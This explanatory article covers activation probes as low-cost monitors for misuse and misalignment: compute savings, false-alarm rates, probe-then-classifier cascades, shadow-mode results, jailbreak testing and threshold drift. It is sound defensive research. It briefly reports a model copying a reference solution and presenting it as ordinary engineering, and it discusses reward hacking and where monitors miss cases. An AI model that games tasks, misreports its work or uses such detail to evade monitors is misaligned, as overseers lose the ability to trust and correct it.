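A probe takes very little extra compute because it reads activations the model has already computed. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares using a linear probe on every layer with running a separate model of 4 billion parameters. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, the probes need 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, arithmetic operations per token. The separate model needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that probes use about a millionth of the compute that medium-sized language models need as monitors.

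The saving is smaller if the probe needs a model of its own. The Japanese company Rakuten uses probes to find personal data in text. Goodfire's *Rakuten SAE Probes for PII Detection* reports that these probes cost 10 to 500 times less than common set-ups in which a language model judges the text. The probes read a second model that runs alongside the main one, which probably explains the smaller saving.

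### False alarms at scale

McKenzie and colleagues built probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm. According to a forum post about the work, the probes caught about 43 percent of these conversations at a false alarm rate of 1 percent, compared with about 55 percent for a prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama model. If a service handled a million conversations a day and 100 of them were of this kind, a probe would raise about 10,000 false alarms and 43 correct ones, or about one correct alarm in every 230.

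A probe like this can't block users on its own, but it can select conversations for a monitor that uses more compute. In this example, the second monitor would have 99 percent less to process, but it would never receive the 57 cases that the probe missed. The probe therefore needs a low threshold, which passes on many harmless conversations but misses few harmful ones.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds. Their system passes inputs with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending 8 percent of inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. A version of the system that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did better than Flash, although the error bars are wide and mostly overlap.

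### A month of real traffic

The most detailed figures from real use come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes separate language models that screen prompts and replies to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, this screening raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

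Cunningham and colleagues use a linear probe as the first stage of their monitor. It reads all layers while Claude is writing, so it has to score unfinished text, but each training label describes a whole exchange. If two exchanges share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a 50 percent probability of harm throughout the opening. The researchers instead averaged the scores over 16 tokens and weighted each position's error by the exponential of that average. A position with an average of −3 then counts about 1/400 as much as one with an average of +3. The probe can therefore rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, but it is penalized heavily for a confident false alarm.

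When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a text classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe still counts toward the combined decision because its errors overlap less with the text classifier's than a second text classifier's do. But on its own, the probe flagged more harmless science questions than the text classifiers did.

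From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, scoring real traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5 percent of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05 percent. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so 0.05 percent is roughly an upper limit on the false alarm rate.

| System | Relative computing cost (%) | Refusals on real traffic (%) | Serious vulnerabilities found by testers |
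|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073 | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038 | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036 | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5 | 0.050 | 1 in 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 percent with the earlier 0.38 percent, but two of their own systems without probes refused less. The probe's clear benefit is an eightfold reduction in computation compared with the two text classifiers. It is less certain that the probe made the system harder to break. Testers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with the 1.7 expected at the two text classifiers' rate, and that difference could easily be luck.

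Anthropic has since extended the design. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a probe that screens all of Fable 5's traffic for cyberattacks and passes suspicious conversations to a text classifier. The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, after 27 turns on average. Nobody was trying to get past the monitor in those attempts. Testers at the UK's AI Security Institute who did try got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours, but could not reliably complete long attacks.

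OpenAI uses activation probes to monitor its models internally. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists these probes as "Layer 0", followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and human responders. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes using probes for real-time detection of reward hacking, in which a model cheats to score well on a task.

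### Alarm rates that move

Running a monitor on real traffic is the best way to measure its cost and how often it fires. Staff can review flagged cases to count false alarms, whose number can't be predicted reliably from artificial datasets. They can also see whether scores drift as users' requests change.

The alarm rate can change for several reasons, however. The thresholds can shift between kinds of text, as they did for lie detectors. The model can also change, which can require a new probe. For a public contest to break Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic used another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had to train a new probe on that model's activations. Labelled examples from the new setting can improve detection. McKenzie and colleagues raised the average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94 by adding 32 of them, and above 0.97 by adding 256.

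The number of alarms can also change because the operator moved the threshold. Anthropic's *Fable Safeguards Jailbreak Framework* says that the company deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that after an update in August, the system handed about 85 percent fewer biology questions to a less capable model. The number of alarms alone would not show whether such a drop came from the update or from users asking less about biology.

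### Cases that nobody labelled

Real traffic is much less informative about missed cases than about false alarms, because staff mostly review what a monitor flags. They could check a random sample of the rest, but harmful conversations are rare. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is harmful, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

A common substitute is to compare one monitor with another. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method without probes, in which Claude rates the safety of each conversation right after replying. At a 1 percent false alarm rate, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. These figures don't account for harmful conversations that both missed.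 Since June, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed.

### Useful alarms with the wrong name

An alarm can be useful even when the score doesn't measure what its name suggests. During most of Mythos 5's post-training, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript, and another model sorted the highest-scoring ones for human review. A probe for "feeling bored" flagged a transcript in which Mythos 5 had copied a reference solution from a project's history and presented the result as ordinary engineering. The transcript was worth investigating, but the score is poor evidence that Mythos 5 was bored.

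Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it had found with the probes, but never used the scores directly as a training signal. A score used as a target for training or selection can stop tracking the behaviour it was meant to measure.

Anthropic also used probes to check a second method, which translates activations into short descriptions that are sometimes wrong. It used both methods to look for signs that the model was thinking about how its code would be graded. Probe scores were higher on transcripts where the descriptions mentioned grading, but both methods use the same activations, so they could share a mistake. Observation alone can't show that thoughts about grading affect the code, so the researchers steered a related version of the model away from the grading directions. That version became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls or to announce that it had followed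 the user's instructions, but its solutions stayed mostly the same.
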